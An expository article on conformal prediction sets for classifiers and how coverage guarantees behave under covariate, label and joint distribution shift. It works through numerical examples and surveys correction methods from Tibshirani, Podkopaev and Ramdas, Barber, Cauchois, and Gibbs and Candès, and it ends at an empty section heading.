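# Conformal prediction under distribution shift for image, medical and text classifiers

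## How prediction sets are built, and what a shift breaks

Conformal prediction turns a classifier's output into a set of labels, called the prediction set, that contains the true label at a rate the user chooses in advance, such as 90%. The method works with any classifier, however accurate, and does not assume that the data follow a particular distribution. It does require that the inputs the classifier receives in use resemble the labelled examples used to calibrate the sets. When they do not, statisticians call this a distribution shift. Shifts are common. For example, a chest X-ray model may be moved to a hospital with different scanners and patients, or a news classifier built in a quiet year may be used during an election.

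An ordinary classifier returns a single label. Most neural networks also give every possible label a probability through a last step, the softmax, which makes the outputs positive and makes them add up to one. This step doesn't ensure that the probabilities are accurate, so a network that gives pneumonia a probability of 0.95 may be right about 95% of such images or about 70% of them. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) therefore treats the softmax as a heuristic notion of uncertainty. Conformal prediction uses labelled examples that the network never saw in training to measure how poorly the true label tends to score, and then returns every label that scores no worse than that. Unlike a single label, a set such as "pneumonia or fluid in the lungs" shows a doctor which diagnoses remain possible and,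 by the number of labels, how unsure the classifier is.

Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik published an early form of conformal prediction in 1998, and Vovk, Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out the theory in a 2005 book, *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*. Full conformal prediction, the general form of the method, refits the model for every candidate label of every new input, which takes a lot of computation for a neural network. In 2002 Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced split conformal prediction, which fits the model once and is the usual choice for image classifiers. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) traces this history and treats the split method as a special case of the full one.

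### Split conformal prediction, step by step

1. Set aside n labelled examples that played no part in training. They form the calibration set. Choose a tolerated miss rate α; α = 0.1 asks for 90% coverage.
2. Choose a conformal score s(x, y), a number that says how badly label y fits input x according to the classifier. Higher means a worse fit. The simplest choice is one minus the probability of the label.
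3. Compute the score of the true label for each calibration example, and sort the n scores.
4. Take the k-th smallest score, where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up. This is the threshold.
5. For a new input, compute the score of every possible label and return all labels that score at or below the threshold.

For example, a classifier might sort news articles into business, technology, world and sport, with n = 19 calibration articles and α = 0.1. Then (n+1)(1−α) = 20 × 0.9 = 18, so k = 18 and the threshold is the 18th-smallest calibration score. If the true-label scores, in order, are 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.07, 0.09, 0.11, 0.14, 0.18, 0.21, 0.26, 0.31, 0.36, 0.42, 0.48, 0.56, 0.63, 0.72, 0.78 and 0.93, the threshold is 0.78. If the classifier then gives a new article probabilities of 0.50 for business, 0.30 for technology, 0.15 for world and 0.05 for sport, the scores (one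 minus each probability) are 0.50, 0.70, 0.85 and 0.95. Only business and technology score below 0.78, so they form the prediction set.

We can build the same set using p-values, which show more clearly what the threshold does. For each candidate label, we add its score to the 19 calibration scores. The label's p-value is the share of these 20 scores that are at least as high as its own, and it measures how surprising the observation would be if that label were the true one. Business gets 6/20, technology 4/20, world 2/20 and sport 1/20. The set keeps every label whose p-value exceeds α, here 0.1, so it excludes sport and also world, whose p-value is exactly 0.1.

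The "+1" in the formula for k matters most when calibration data are scarce. With ten examples, the ninth-lowest score covers 90% of them, but using it as the threshold would cover new inputs only 9/11 of the time, or 82%. The formula gives k = 10 and a coverage of 10/11, or 91%. With eight examples or fewer, k exceeds n at α = 0.1, so no calibration score is high enough and the procedure returns every label for every input.

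### Why the sets cover the true label

The proof uses only the ranks of the scores. Let S₁ to S₁₉ be the calibration scores and S₂₀ the score of the new article's true label. In practice we don't know S₂₀, because we don't know the true label, but the proof needs only its rank among the others. We assume for now that no two scores are equal.

1. The prediction set contains the true label exactly when S₂₀ is no larger than the 18th smallest of S₁ to S₁₉.
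2. That happens exactly when S₂₀ is among the 18 smallest of all twenty scores. If S₂₀ lies below the threshold, at most 17 other scores lie below S₂₀; if it lies above, at least 18 do.
3. **Exchangeability enters here:** S₂₀ is equally likely to hold any of the twenty ranks.
4. The probability that it holds one of the lowest 18 is therefore 18/20, or 90%.

For general n, the coverage is k/(n+1), which is at least 1 − α and at most 1 − α + 1/(n+1). Ties between scores can raise coverage but never push it below 1 − α. None of the four steps assumes that the classifier is accurate, so the guarantee holds even for a useless one.

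Exchangeability means that shuffling the calibration examples and the new example does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a single pool. Randomly splitting one dataset into calibration and test parts therefore satisfies the condition. Coverage measured on such a split will be near 90% regardless of the classifier's coverage at another hospital.

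The condition also explains why the calibration examples must stay out of training. A network fits the examples it trains on, so it gives their true labels lower scores than the true labels of new examples. If the training examples were reused for calibration, a new example's score would tend to rank high among theirs, and the third step would fail even without a distribution shift.

### LAC, APS and RAPS

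The proof accepts any score, which leaves the choice to the user, and the choice decides how useful the sets are. Three scores dominate the work on classifiers. LAC, short for least ambiguous set-valued classifier, is the score from the worked example: one minus the label's probability. APS, for adaptive prediction sets, ranks the labels from most to least probable and adds up the probabilities down to and including the label in question. RAPS, the regularized form of APS, adds a penalty λ for each rank by which a label lies beyond a cut-off rank. Kasa and Taylor (2023), in *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift*, set λ to 0.1 and the cut-off to rank 2 for transformer networks, and the table applies those values to the news article. (They call LAC "THR" and use the probability itself as the score, which reverses the direction but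 yields the same kind of set.)

| Label | Probability | LAC | APS | RAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Technology | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| World | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| Sport | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.20 |

Each score needs its own threshold, which the user computes by rescoring the calibration set with that score. If the 18th smallest APS score were 0.90, the plain rule would return business and technology for the earlier article. It would return an empty set for an easy article to which the classifier gives 0.97 for sport, because no label would have an APS score at or below 0.90. Angelopoulos and Bates avoid this by adding the next label in the ranking, which brings the running total to the threshold or past it. Their version returns sport for the sport article and business, technology and world for the earlier one.

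APS is based on an imaginary classifier with perfect probabilities. Its user could add labels from most to least probable until the total passed 90%, and the resulting sets would contain the true label 90% of the time on every kind of input. Real probabilities are imperfect, so APS uses the running total as a score and sets the stopping point from the calibration data. LAC tends to give the smallest sets on average, but it covers hard inputs too rarely and easy ones too often. APS spreads coverage more evenly but produces larger sets, in part because it can include many improbable labels. The penalty in RAPS raises the scores of those labels, which widens the gap between technology and world in the table from 0.15 to 0.25. On a problem with a thousand classes, the penalty makes the sets considerably smaller, though Kasa and Taylor note that they remain larger than those of LAC.

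### Coverage without small sets

High coverage is easy to achieve and not useful on its own. A procedure that returns all four news topics for every article always covers the true one. Si, Park and colleagues (2023) make this point in *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* before stating their guarantee, and aim for the smallest sets that satisfy it. A procedure can even achieve exactly 90% coverage without looking at the article, by returning all labels 90% of the time and none otherwise.

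A conformal score made of random noise has much the same effect. Each of the four labels would enter the set about 90% of the time, regardless of the input, so the sets would hold 3.6 labels on average. Coverage would still be 90%, as the proof guarantees. Researchers therefore have to report the average set size along with coverage, because a method that restores coverage after a shift by returning nearly every label has not solved the problem.

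### Three things that "90% coverage" can mean

The proof above establishes marginal coverage, the share of all test inputs whose prediction set contains the true label. This share is averaged over all kinds of input and all calibration sets the user might have drawn. Coverage can be lower than the average for some kinds of input, or for the calibration set the user actually drew.

Suppose 90% of a clinic's scans show healthy lungs and 10% show a disease. A procedure that always returns the single label "healthy" has 90% marginal coverage but misses every sick patient. Class-conditional coverage, which is computed separately for each true class, is 100% for the healthy and 0% for the sick. Kasa and Taylor found a similar gap in real data when they applied LAC to PlantNet-300k, a collection of plant photographs in which 80% of the species account for only 11% of the images. With one standard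 network, ResNet-152, marginal coverage was 89.9%, but coverage was below 90% for 774 species, or 72%. That count somewhat overstates the problem, because a species with only one or two test photographs falls below 90% after a single miss. But the average of the per-species coverage rates was 50.5%, which is far too low to be explained by small samples.

When inputs vary continuously, no useful procedure can guarantee the stronger property of 90% coverage for each individual input. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that any method with such a guarantee for all distributions must include every label, however implausible, with probability at least 90%. A 90% guarantee therefore does not mean that the prediction set for a particular patient has a 90% chance of containing the correct label.

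The coverage guarantee also averages over calibration sets, but a user has only one, which may give lower coverage than the average. With 19 calibration examples and no tied scores, the long-run coverage from a given calibration set follows a Beta(18, 2) distribution. Its mean is the intended 90%, but its standard deviation is 6.5 percentage points, and about one calibration set in five leads to coverage below 85%. With 999 examples, the standard deviation falls to just under one point. Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu (2026), in *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers*, also warn that when an image classifier has few labelled examples, a user who asks for 90% coverage may observe something closer to 85%.

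A PAC guarantee, for "probably approximately correct", deals with this by putting a limit on bad luck. The user picks a miss rate ε and a failure probability δ, and the procedure must satisfy

P( miss rate on new inputs ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the probability is over the draw of the calibration set. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, at least 95% of calibration sets must lead to coverage of 90% or better. The remedy is a stricter threshold. Given 500 calibration examples, ordinary split conformal prediction takes the 451st smallest score, while the PAC version has to take the 462nd. The sets grow a little in exchange. At these settings the PAC version also needs at least 29 calibration examples before it can exclude any label at all, against nine for marginal coverage. And it needs the examples to be independent draws from one distribution, a stronger condition than exchangeability.

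### Covariate, label and joint shift

Under a distribution shift, the labelled calibration data come from one distribution, the source, and the classifier is used on another, the target. The joint probability of an input x and a label y factors as p(x)·p(y | x) or as p(y)·p(x | y). Two of the three common types of shift are defined by the assumption that only one factor differs between source and target.

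Under covariate shift, the input distribution p(x) changes, but the probability of each label given an input stays the same. For example, a hospital may calibrate a lung model on patients of all ages, then use it in a geriatric ward. The scans differ as a group, but the probability of each diagnosis for a given scan is unchanged. Similarly, a text classifier might move from long newspaper articles to short ones, while any given article would still have the same topic.

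Label shift means that the class frequencies p(y) change while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. Si and colleagues give the example of a pandemic, in which a disease reaches a much larger share of the population but shows up in patients the same way as before. The Olympic Games cause label shift for a news classifier because sports stories become more common but still read the same way.

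In joint shift, inputs and labels change together and neither restriction applies. A second hospital may have different scanners, a different share of sick patients, and radiologists who use a different threshold between "normal" and "abnormal". When a sentiment classifier is moved from product reviews to social media, the share of complaints and the subjects change, and sarcasm reverses the meaning of some words of praise.

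The distinction matters because the two restricted kinds of shift each leave part of the data distribution unchanged, and a correction can use that part. Importance weights, which count a source example more heavily the more typical it is of the target, rely on it. But it is seldom clear from the data which kind of shift has occurred, and patients in the geriatric ward could easily have a different disease rate from patients elsewhere with similar scans.

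### What fails, and when

All three kinds of shift break the same step of the proof. If the calibration examples come from one hospital and the new example from another, shuffling the twenty examples would change their joint distribution, so the new score may no longer be equally likely to hold any rank. The threshold is still the one calculated from the source data. Coverage on the target is therefore the share of target inputs whose true-label score is at or below 0.78, and the procedure does not guarantee that this share will be 90%.

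Under a shift, coverage rises above the requested level if the target data are easier than the source data, and stays the same if the distribution of true-label scores does not change. The dangerous case is a fall in coverage, which can happen at the clinic that always answered "healthy". If the disease rate rises from 10% to 40%, and every scan is as typical of its class as before, marginal coverage drops from 90% to 60% even though the classifier and threshold are unchanged.

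Shifts usually lower coverage because a classifier makes more mistakes on unfamiliar material and assigns low probabilities to the true labels. When the classifier spreads its probability over many labels, more of them pass the threshold and the sets grow. This growth is a useful warning even if it is not enough to keep coverage on target. Kasa and Taylor found both larger sets and coverage below target on altered versions of the ImageNet photographs.

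When a classifier is confidently wrong, its prediction set gives no such warning. Suppose the news classifier is given a technology article in an unfamiliar style and assigns 0.93 to business and 0.04 to technology. The true label's LAC score is 0.96, above the threshold of 0.78, so the prediction set contains only business. A reader would take the single label as a sign of high certainty, even though the set omits the true label.

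On familiar inputs, an accurate classifier's single label is mostly right, and a user could often do without the prediction set. Users most need a reliable list of alternatives when the classifier is applied at a new hospital or to unfamiliar text, but Si and colleagues observe that the standard guarantee no longer holds there.

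## What theorems guarantee after a shift

The proof of coverage requires the new score to be equally likely to hold any rank among the calibration scores, which is no longer true after a shift. Several other conditions can replace this one. Some specify the shift exactly, for example through the new class frequencies. Others only limit its size, or require a steady supply of true labels instead of knowledge of the shift. The strictest conditions restore the original guarantee of at least 1 − α marginal coverage on the target distribution. Under looser conditions, the guarantee is weaker or the prediction sets are larger.

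For the clinic that always answers "healthy", marginal coverage fell from 90% to 60% when the disease rate rose from 10% to 40%.

### Covariate shift with known weights

Under covariate shift, only the distribution of the inputs changes. The importance weight of an input is its density in the target divided by its density in the source, w(x) = q(x)/p(x), so an input with weight 3 is three times as common in the target as in the source. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) proved in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* that conformal prediction keeps its guarantee if the user knows these weights and uses them to compute the threshold.

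For a new input x, calibration example i receives this share of the total weight:

w(xᵢ) / ( w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x) )

The new input receives the remaining share. The score of its true label is unknown, so the method places this share at infinity, the worst possible score. The user then adds up the shares, starting from the lowest calibration score, and sets the threshold at the first score where the sum reaches 1 − α. If the calibration shares sum to less than 1 − α, the threshold is infinite and the prediction set contains every label. With equal weights, the threshold is the same k-th smallest score as in the ordinary method.

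For example, suppose nine calibration examples have the scores 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9, and α = 0.2. Without weights, k = ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, so the threshold is the eighth-smallest score, 0.8. Now suppose the three highest-scoring examples have weight 3 and the other six have weight 1. The table shows the cumulative shares of the total weight for a new input of weight 1, which makes the total 16, and for one of weight 4, which makes it 19.

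| Scores up to | Weight so far | Share if the new input has weight 1 | Share if it has weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6 | 37.5% | 31.6% |
| 0.7 | 9 | 56.3% | 47.4% |
| 0.8 | 12 | 75.0% | 63.2% |
| 0.9 | 15 | 93.8% | 78.9% |
| ∞ | 16 or 19 | 100% | 100% |

For the input of weight 1, the sum passes 80% at a score of 0.9, so the threshold rises from 0.8 to 0.9. Examples that are hard for the classifier are more common in the target, so the sets have to grow to cover them. For the input of weight 4, the nine calibration examples hold only 78.9% of the weight, so the threshold is infinite. This happens whenever the new input's share of the weight exceeds α. Such an input is typical of the target but rare in the source, and the calibration set contains too little evidence about similar inputs to exclude any label.

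The proof changes one step of the rank argument. Suppose we shuffle the n calibration examples together with the new one and don't mark which is new. If the examples are exchangeable, each is the new one with probability 1/(n+1). Under covariate shift, the joint density with example i as the new one is the source density of all n+1 examples multiplied by w(xᵢ), because p(y | x) is the same in both distributions and cancels. The probability that example i is the new one is therefore its weight divided by the sum of all n+1 weights, which is its share in the formula. Tibshirani and colleagues call this property weighted exchangeability.

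The user needs the weights only up to a constant factor, which cancels when the weights are normalized. The source must contain every kind of input that occurs in the target, or some weights are infinite. The weights are simplest when the shift acts through a single variable. Suppose 30% of a hospital's patients are elderly, a geriatric ward treats only elderly patients, and elderly patients' scans are alike in both places. The weights are then 1/0.3 for the elderly and 0 for everyone else, so the method amounts to calibrating on elderly patients alone.

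That example also shows the cost of weighting, since 70% of the calibration scans no longer count. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size,

(Σw)² / Σw²,

where both sums run over the calibration examples. In the example with nine scores it is 15²/33, or about 6.8. The loss can be much greater when a few examples carry most of the weight. If ten of 500 calibration scans have weight 100 and the other 490 have weight 1, the 500 scans are worth about 22. Coverage then varies widely from one calibration set to the next, just as it does with a small unweighted set.

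Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of aircraft wing noise, each with five input variables. This was a regression problem, so the method returned an interval of values instead of a set of labels. They simulated a covariate shift by resampling the test data with weights they chose. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary 90% intervals covered an average of 90.2% of the unshifted test data but only 82.2% of the shifted data. Using the true weights raised coverage of the shifted data to 90.8%. Coverage then varied more between splits than it did without a shift, by about as much as expected from the smaller effective sample size.

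In practice the weights are rarely known. Tibshirani and colleagues also estimated them by training a second model to distinguish source inputs from target inputs. If this model assigns an input probability p̂ of coming from the target, the estimated weight is p̂/(1 − p̂). Average coverage was 91.0%, but the wing data has only five variables, while an X-ray has thousands of pixels. A model that can always distinguish two hospitals' images outputs probabilities near 0 and 1, which makes the weights useless. Even on the wing data, one of the two estimators sometimes gave a probability of exactly 1, so the researchers capped its output to avoid infinite weights.

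If the weights are wrong, the guarantee applies to the distribution for which they would be right, not to the target distribution. Unlabelled target data also cannot show whether p(y | x) has stayed the same. If radiologists at the new hospital define "abnormal" differently, even perfect weights for the images will not restore coverage.

### Label shift with known class frequencies

Under label shift, the weights depend only on the class. The weight for class y is w(y) = q(y)/p(y), its frequency in the target divided by its frequency in the source. The user needs one number per class instead of a function on the space of all images. The same argument about shuffled examples applies, with w(yᵢ) in place of w(xᵢ). Angelopoulos and colleagues treat the two corrections as a single strategy.

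Under label shift, the weight of a new example depends on its class, which is unknown. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, therefore compute a separate threshold for each candidate label. To decide whether "sick" belongs in the prediction set, they give the new example the weight of a sick patient, compute the threshold, and compare it with the score of "sick". They then do the same for "healthy". If the class weights are exact, marginal coverage on the target distribution is at least 1 − α.

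At the clinic, a sick patient has weight 0.4/0.1 = 4 and a healthy one has weight 0.6/0.9 = 2/3. Suppose the calibration set contains 90 healthy and 10 sick patients, α is 0.1, and every sick patient's true label scores higher than every healthy patient's. The ordinary threshold is the 91st smallest score, which is the lowest of the ten sick scores. A new sick patient's score falls at or below it with probability 1/11, so marginal coverage after the shift is 60% + 40% × 1/11, or about 64%.

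With class weights, the 90 healthy patients have a total weight of 60 and the ten sick patients have a total weight of 40. For the candidate label "sick", the total is 104, and 90% of that is 93.6. The healthy scores contribute 60 and each sick score adds 4, so the threshold is the ninth-lowest sick score. For the candidate label "healthy", the same calculation gives the eighth-lowest sick score. The sets now cover all healthy patients and 9/11 of the sick ones, so marginal coverage is 93%. The effective sample size is 50, half the number of calibration patients.

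This correction does not improve the classifier. If the clinic's model cannot distinguish sick patients from healthy ones at all, the scores for "sick" have the same distribution in both groups. Coverage is back above 90%, but about 82% of all patients receive a set with both labels, which does not narrow the diagnosis.

Errors in the class weights directly affect coverage. Suppose the clinic believes that the disease rate has risen to 20% when it is really 40%. The weights become 2 for sick patients and 8/9 for healthy ones, and the threshold for "sick" drops to the sixth-lowest sick score. Marginal coverage is then 60% + 40% × 6/11, or 82%. Users can estimate class weights from unlabelled target data, but Podkopaev and Ramdas prove coverage with estimated weights only as the amount of data used for the estimates grows without bound, not for any particular sample size.

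In a simulation with three classes, Podkopaev and Ramdas changed the class frequencies from 10%, 60% and 30% to 30%, 20% and 50%. The ordinary sets missed their coverage target after the shift even though the classifier had the exact class probabilities for the source, so a better source classifier would not have helped. Class weights restored coverage. On a dataset of wine ratings, the true weights brought coverage close to the target, and estimated weights gave slightly lower coverage.

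The guarantee fails if the inputs within a class change, for instance because a new scanner makes healthy lungs look different. It also fails if the target contains a class that the source lacks. A disease that emerged after the clinic collected its calibration data would have an infinite weight and no calibration scores to apply it to.

### Shifts of unknown form

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, make no assumption about the type of shift. Their theorem bounds the loss of coverage by the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event under two distributions. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

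Suppose all the calibration examples come from one hospital and the new patient from another, and let d be the total variation distance between the two hospitals' distributions. The threshold depends only on the first hospital's data, so the probability that the true label scores at or below it differs between the hospitals by at most d. Coverage at the second hospital is therefore at least 1 − α − d.

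Coverage loss can reach this limit. At the clinic, only the class frequencies changed, by 30 percentage points, so the distance is 0.3, and coverage fell by the full 30 points.

The theorem of Barber and colleagues also handles data that drift over time or depend on one another. The user gives each calibration example a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, higher for examples that seem more likely to resemble the new one. Unlike importance weights, these must be fixed before the user sees the data. The threshold then follows from the same weighted rule as before, with a weight of 1 for the new example, and

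coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σᵢ w̃ᵢ · d_TV( R(Z), R(Zⁱ) ), where w̃ᵢ = wᵢ / (1 + Σⱼ wⱼ).

Here Z is the sequence of calibration examples followed by the new one, Zⁱ is the same sequence with example i and the new example swapped, and R turns a sequence of examples into the sequence of their scores. Each distance d_TV measures how much the swap changes the distribution of the scores. If the data are exchangeable, every distance is zero and the full guarantee holds, whatever weights the user chose.

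When the examples are independent, each distance is at most twice the distance between the distributions of example i and the new example. Using this bound makes the guarantee easier to interpret but looser. For the clinic, it guarantees coverage of only about 30%, compared with 60% from the simpler argument.

The bound depends on the scores, not on the images. A new scanner might change every pixel slightly, making the two hospitals' images easy to tell apart and the distance between their distributions close to 1. But if the change does not affect the classifier's outputs, the scores keep the same distribution and coverage does not fall.

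Users normally cannot compute the bound, because its distances depend on the scores of the true labels in the target, and nobody has collected those labels. Unlabelled data cannot fill the gap. Two hospitals could send exactly the same unlabelled images even if labels at one follow the source pattern and radiologists at the other have reversed the meaning of "normal" and "abnormal". Coverage would hold at the first hospital and collapse at the second. With enough labelled target data, a user could estimate the distances, but could also calibrate on those data directly. Barber and colleagues therefore describe the bound as meaningless when it is very large, and leave open whether a method could detect from the data that coverage is likely to fail.

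They argue that rough knowledge of the shift is enough to choose good weights. If the data drift gradually, recent examples should get more weight, and a natural choice is to multiply the weight by a factor ρ for each step into the past. If the total variation distance to the new example grows by at most ε per step, the loss of coverage is at most 2ε/(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.99 and ε = 0.0001, the loss is at most two percentage points. After an abrupt change k steps ago, the loss is at most ρᵏ. With the same ρ, this bound is 37 points for k = 100 and 5 points for k = 300.

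Faster decay of the weights gives more protection against shift but leaves fewer effective examples. With ρ = 0.99, the effective sample size never exceeds 199, however many past examples there are. Setting all the weights to zero makes the bound on lost coverage zero, but the prediction sets then contain every label.

Barber and colleagues tried this decay factor on two and a half years of data on electricity transfers between two Australian states, another regression problem. Ordinary 90% intervals covered 85.2% of the values. Weighting raised coverage to 89.0% and made the intervals 7% wider. When they shuffled the data, the ordinary intervals covered 89.9%, which confirms that the drift had caused the shortfall.

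### Every shift up to a chosen size

A user who assumes a limit on the size of the shift can get a full coverage guarantee without knowing what kind of shift it is. In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) choose a radius ρ (unrelated to the decay factor above) and build prediction sets whose coverage holds for every target distribution within that distance of the source, whether it differs by covariate shift, label shift or joint shift.

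They measure distance with an f-divergence, which averages a convex function f of the importance weight over the source. With f(t) = ½(t − 1)², this is a form of the chi-squared divergence. At the clinic, 90% of source patients have weight 2/3 and 10% have weight 4, so the divergence is

½ × ( 0.9 × (2/3 − 1)² + 0.1 × (4 − 1)² ) = 0.5.

Now take a threshold that covers a share β of the source. To do the most damage within the allowed radius, a shift moves probability from examples that the sets cover to examples that they miss. For the chi-squared divergence, coverage in this worst case is

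g(β) = β − √( 2ρβ(1 − β) ),

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The user finds the β for which g(β) = 1 − α, then calibrates the sets to reach that higher coverage on the source. For other choices of f, a quick numerical search replaces the formula. Cauchois and colleagues also give a small correction that makes the guarantee exact for a finite calibration set of independent examples. For a target of 90%, the method gives these values:

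| Radius ρ | Worst coverage of ordinary 90% sets | Source coverage needed for 90% in the worst case | Fewest calibration examples that can exclude a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 9 |
| 0.01 | 85.8% | 93.5% | 15 |
| 0.05 | 80.5% | 96.1% | 25 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 99.2% | 118 |

At a radius of 0.5, the worst coverage of an ordinary set is 60%, which is also the coverage at the clinic. The clinic's shift is the most harmful one possible at that distance because all the added patients belong to the group that the sets miss.

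In the last row, if the clinic knew its new class frequencies, it could reach 90% coverage on the target with a threshold that covers 97.5% of the source. Without knowing the form of the shift, it has to cover 99.2% of the source to guard against every shift of the same size. The last few percentage points can require much larger prediction sets, because they come from the examples on which the classifier does worst.

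The full guarantee applies only if the true shift is no larger than the chosen radius ρ, and the size of that shift cannot be estimated from source calibration data alone. If the shift is larger than ρ, coverage declines gradually. A clinic that planned for a radius of 0.05 and met a shift of 0.5 would still be guaranteed about 77% coverage. If the target has true-label scores that never occur in the source, it can be infinitely far from the source under this divergence, and in that case no finite radius is enough.

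Cauchois and colleagues suggest finding regions of the calibration data where the classifier does badly and choosing ρ so that the sets still reach the target coverage there. They call this heuristic, since a future shift may not resemble any variation in the current data. They tested it on new versions of well-known image datasets, which other researchers had built by repeating the original procedures. Ordinary sets covered 88% of the new CIFAR-10 images against a target of 95%, and 80% of the new ImageNet images against a target of 90%. The robust sets covered more in every case and were not much larger.

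*Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) combines this approach with importance weights. Unlabelled target data show how the inputs have changed, so weights can correct for that part of the shift. The data contain no information about changes in p(y | x), so a divergence limit covers those changes. The user still has to choose the limit, but it no longer has to allow for changes in the inputs.

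### Labels that arrive after each prediction

In some applications the true label becomes known soon after the prediction. A user can then correct the sets from their actual record of hits and misses, without knowing anything about the shift. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, do this by adjusting α over time. At step t the method builds a set with miss rate α(t), observes the true label, and computes

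α(t+1) = α(t) + γ( α − err(t) ),

where err(t) is 1 if the set missed the true label and 0 if it contained it. The target α stays fixed, and the step size γ controls how quickly the method reacts. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, each miss lowers α(t) by 0.0045, which makes the next sets larger. Each hit raises it by 0.0005. Nine hits therefore cancel one miss, and α(t) stays level when the sets miss 10% of the time.

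The error bound follows from adding up all the updates:

1. When α(t) falls below 0, the method returns every label, so it cannot miss and α(t) must rise. When α(t) exceeds 1, the method returns an empty set, so it must miss and α(t) falls. As a result, α(t) always stays between −γ and 1 + γ.
2. After T steps, the total change in α(t) equals γ times the sum of all the differences α − err(t).
3. The total change is limited, so the sum is limited too, and dividing by T gives

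| average of err(t) − α | ≤ ( max{α(1), 1 − α(1)} + γ ) / (γT).

With γ = 0.005 and α(1) = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.905/(0.005T), or 181/T. After 18,100 steps it is 0.01, so the sets have missed between 9% and 11% of the labels. A clinic with 50 patients a day would need about a year to reach that point. A larger step size tightens the bound, and with γ = 0.05 the clinic would need only 1,900 steps. But three misses in a row, starting from α(t) = 0.1, would then make the method return every label.

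The bound holds for any classifier and any sequence of data, even one that an adversary designs. It is weaker than it appears because, as its proof shows, if nothing else works, the method can still reach the target coverage on average by switching between sets that contain every label and empty sets.

A guarantee about the long-run average does not protect individual patients. Before the disease rate rose, the clinic's sets missed every sick patient, but their average miss rate was already 10%, so the method would not have corrected them.

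It also does not guarantee coverage in any particular week. Suppose the clinic starts at α(t) = 0.1 and the sets cover each of the first 400 patients, who are easy to classify. By then α(t) has risen to 0.3, so the method is building sets for only 70% coverage. If an outbreak then brings in difficult patients, the sets can miss 67 in a row before α(t) falls below 0 and the method returns every label. The miss rate over the whole period is 14%, well within the bound for 467 steps, but all 67 misses occur within one or two days.

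Gibbs and Candès also bound the error at a single step, under much stronger assumptions. The data must come from a hidden Markov model, in which an unobserved state changes at random and determines the current distribution, and the method must have run long enough to stabilize. Suppose the ideal value of α(t) moves by an average of 0.0001 per step and the calibration scores are otherwise perfect. Even with the best step size, the bound allows the true miss rate to differ from 10% by about 12 percentage points in a typical step. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives a related bound on short-term coverage that does not require a hidden Markov model, advance knowledge of the size of the shift, or a model that stays fixed over time.

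Later variants build the sets differently but keep the update of α(t). For example, *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) also revises the errors from earlier steps that are used to build the sets. The long-run guarantee still holds because it depends only on whether each set contained the true label, but for the same reason it is no stronger for an individual patient.

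The need for labels is the main practical obstacle in medicine. A biopsy result may take weeks, and a patient given an "all clear" may never have a test that could prove it wrong. Gibbs and Candès designed their method for labels that arrive after every prediction. They list delayed or batched labels as an open problem. Their tests used stock prices and election-night vote counts, where the answer soon becomes public.

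### Assumptions, data and guarantees compared

All five methods also need a trained classifier and labelled calibration data. The guarantees in the first four rows are for marginal coverage, averaged over calibration sets.

| Method | Assumption about the shift | What the user must also have | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weights for inputs (Tibshirani and colleagues) | Only p(x) changes, and the source contains every kind of target input | The exact density ratio q(x)/p(x), up to a constant | Coverage of at least 1 − α |
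| Class weights (Podkopaev and Ramdas) | Only p(y) changes, and the source contains every target class | The exact ratio q(y)/p(y) for each class | Coverage of at least 1 − α |
| Fixed weights (Barber and colleagues) | None | Weights chosen before seeing the data | Coverage of at least 1 − α minus a weighted sum of distances, which is unknown without target labels |
| Divergence limit (Cauchois and colleagues) | The target lies within divergence ρ of the source | A value for ρ | Coverage of at least 1 − α for every such target, with larger sets |
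| Adaptive α(t) (Gibbs and Candès) | None | The true label after every prediction | An average miss rate that approaches α over time, with no guarantee for a single patient or week |

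## Simulated label shift on ChestX-ray, AG News and three other datasets

Suppose a news service calibrates its classifier on articles that are 7.7% business and 30.8% each world news, sport and technology. A financial crisis then raises business to 62.5% and lowers each other class to 12.5%. If the prediction sets cover 70% of business articles and 97% of the rest, marginal coverage before the crisis is 0.077 × 70% + 0.923 × 97%, or 95%. Afterwards it falls to 0.625 × 70% + 0.375 × 97%, or 80%, although coverage within each class has not changed.

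The two coverage rates are hypothetical, but the class frequencies come from an experiment by Si and colleagues on AG News, a collection of news articles with 31,900 examples in each of the four classes. The class weights are 62.5/7.7, or 8.1, for business and 0.41 for each of the other three. The service could restore coverage by applying these weights to its calibration examples, but it doesn't know them because nobody has labelled the new articles.

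Unlike Podkopaev and Ramdas, Si and colleagues guarantee coverage at any fixed sample size when the weights are estimated. Their method, PS-W, estimates the class weights from unlabelled target data, calculates how wrong the estimates could be, and enlarges the prediction sets to allow for that error. The guarantee is PAC, and its failure probability δ also includes the chance that the unlabelled target sample is unrepresentative.

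### Estimating class weights from predicted labels

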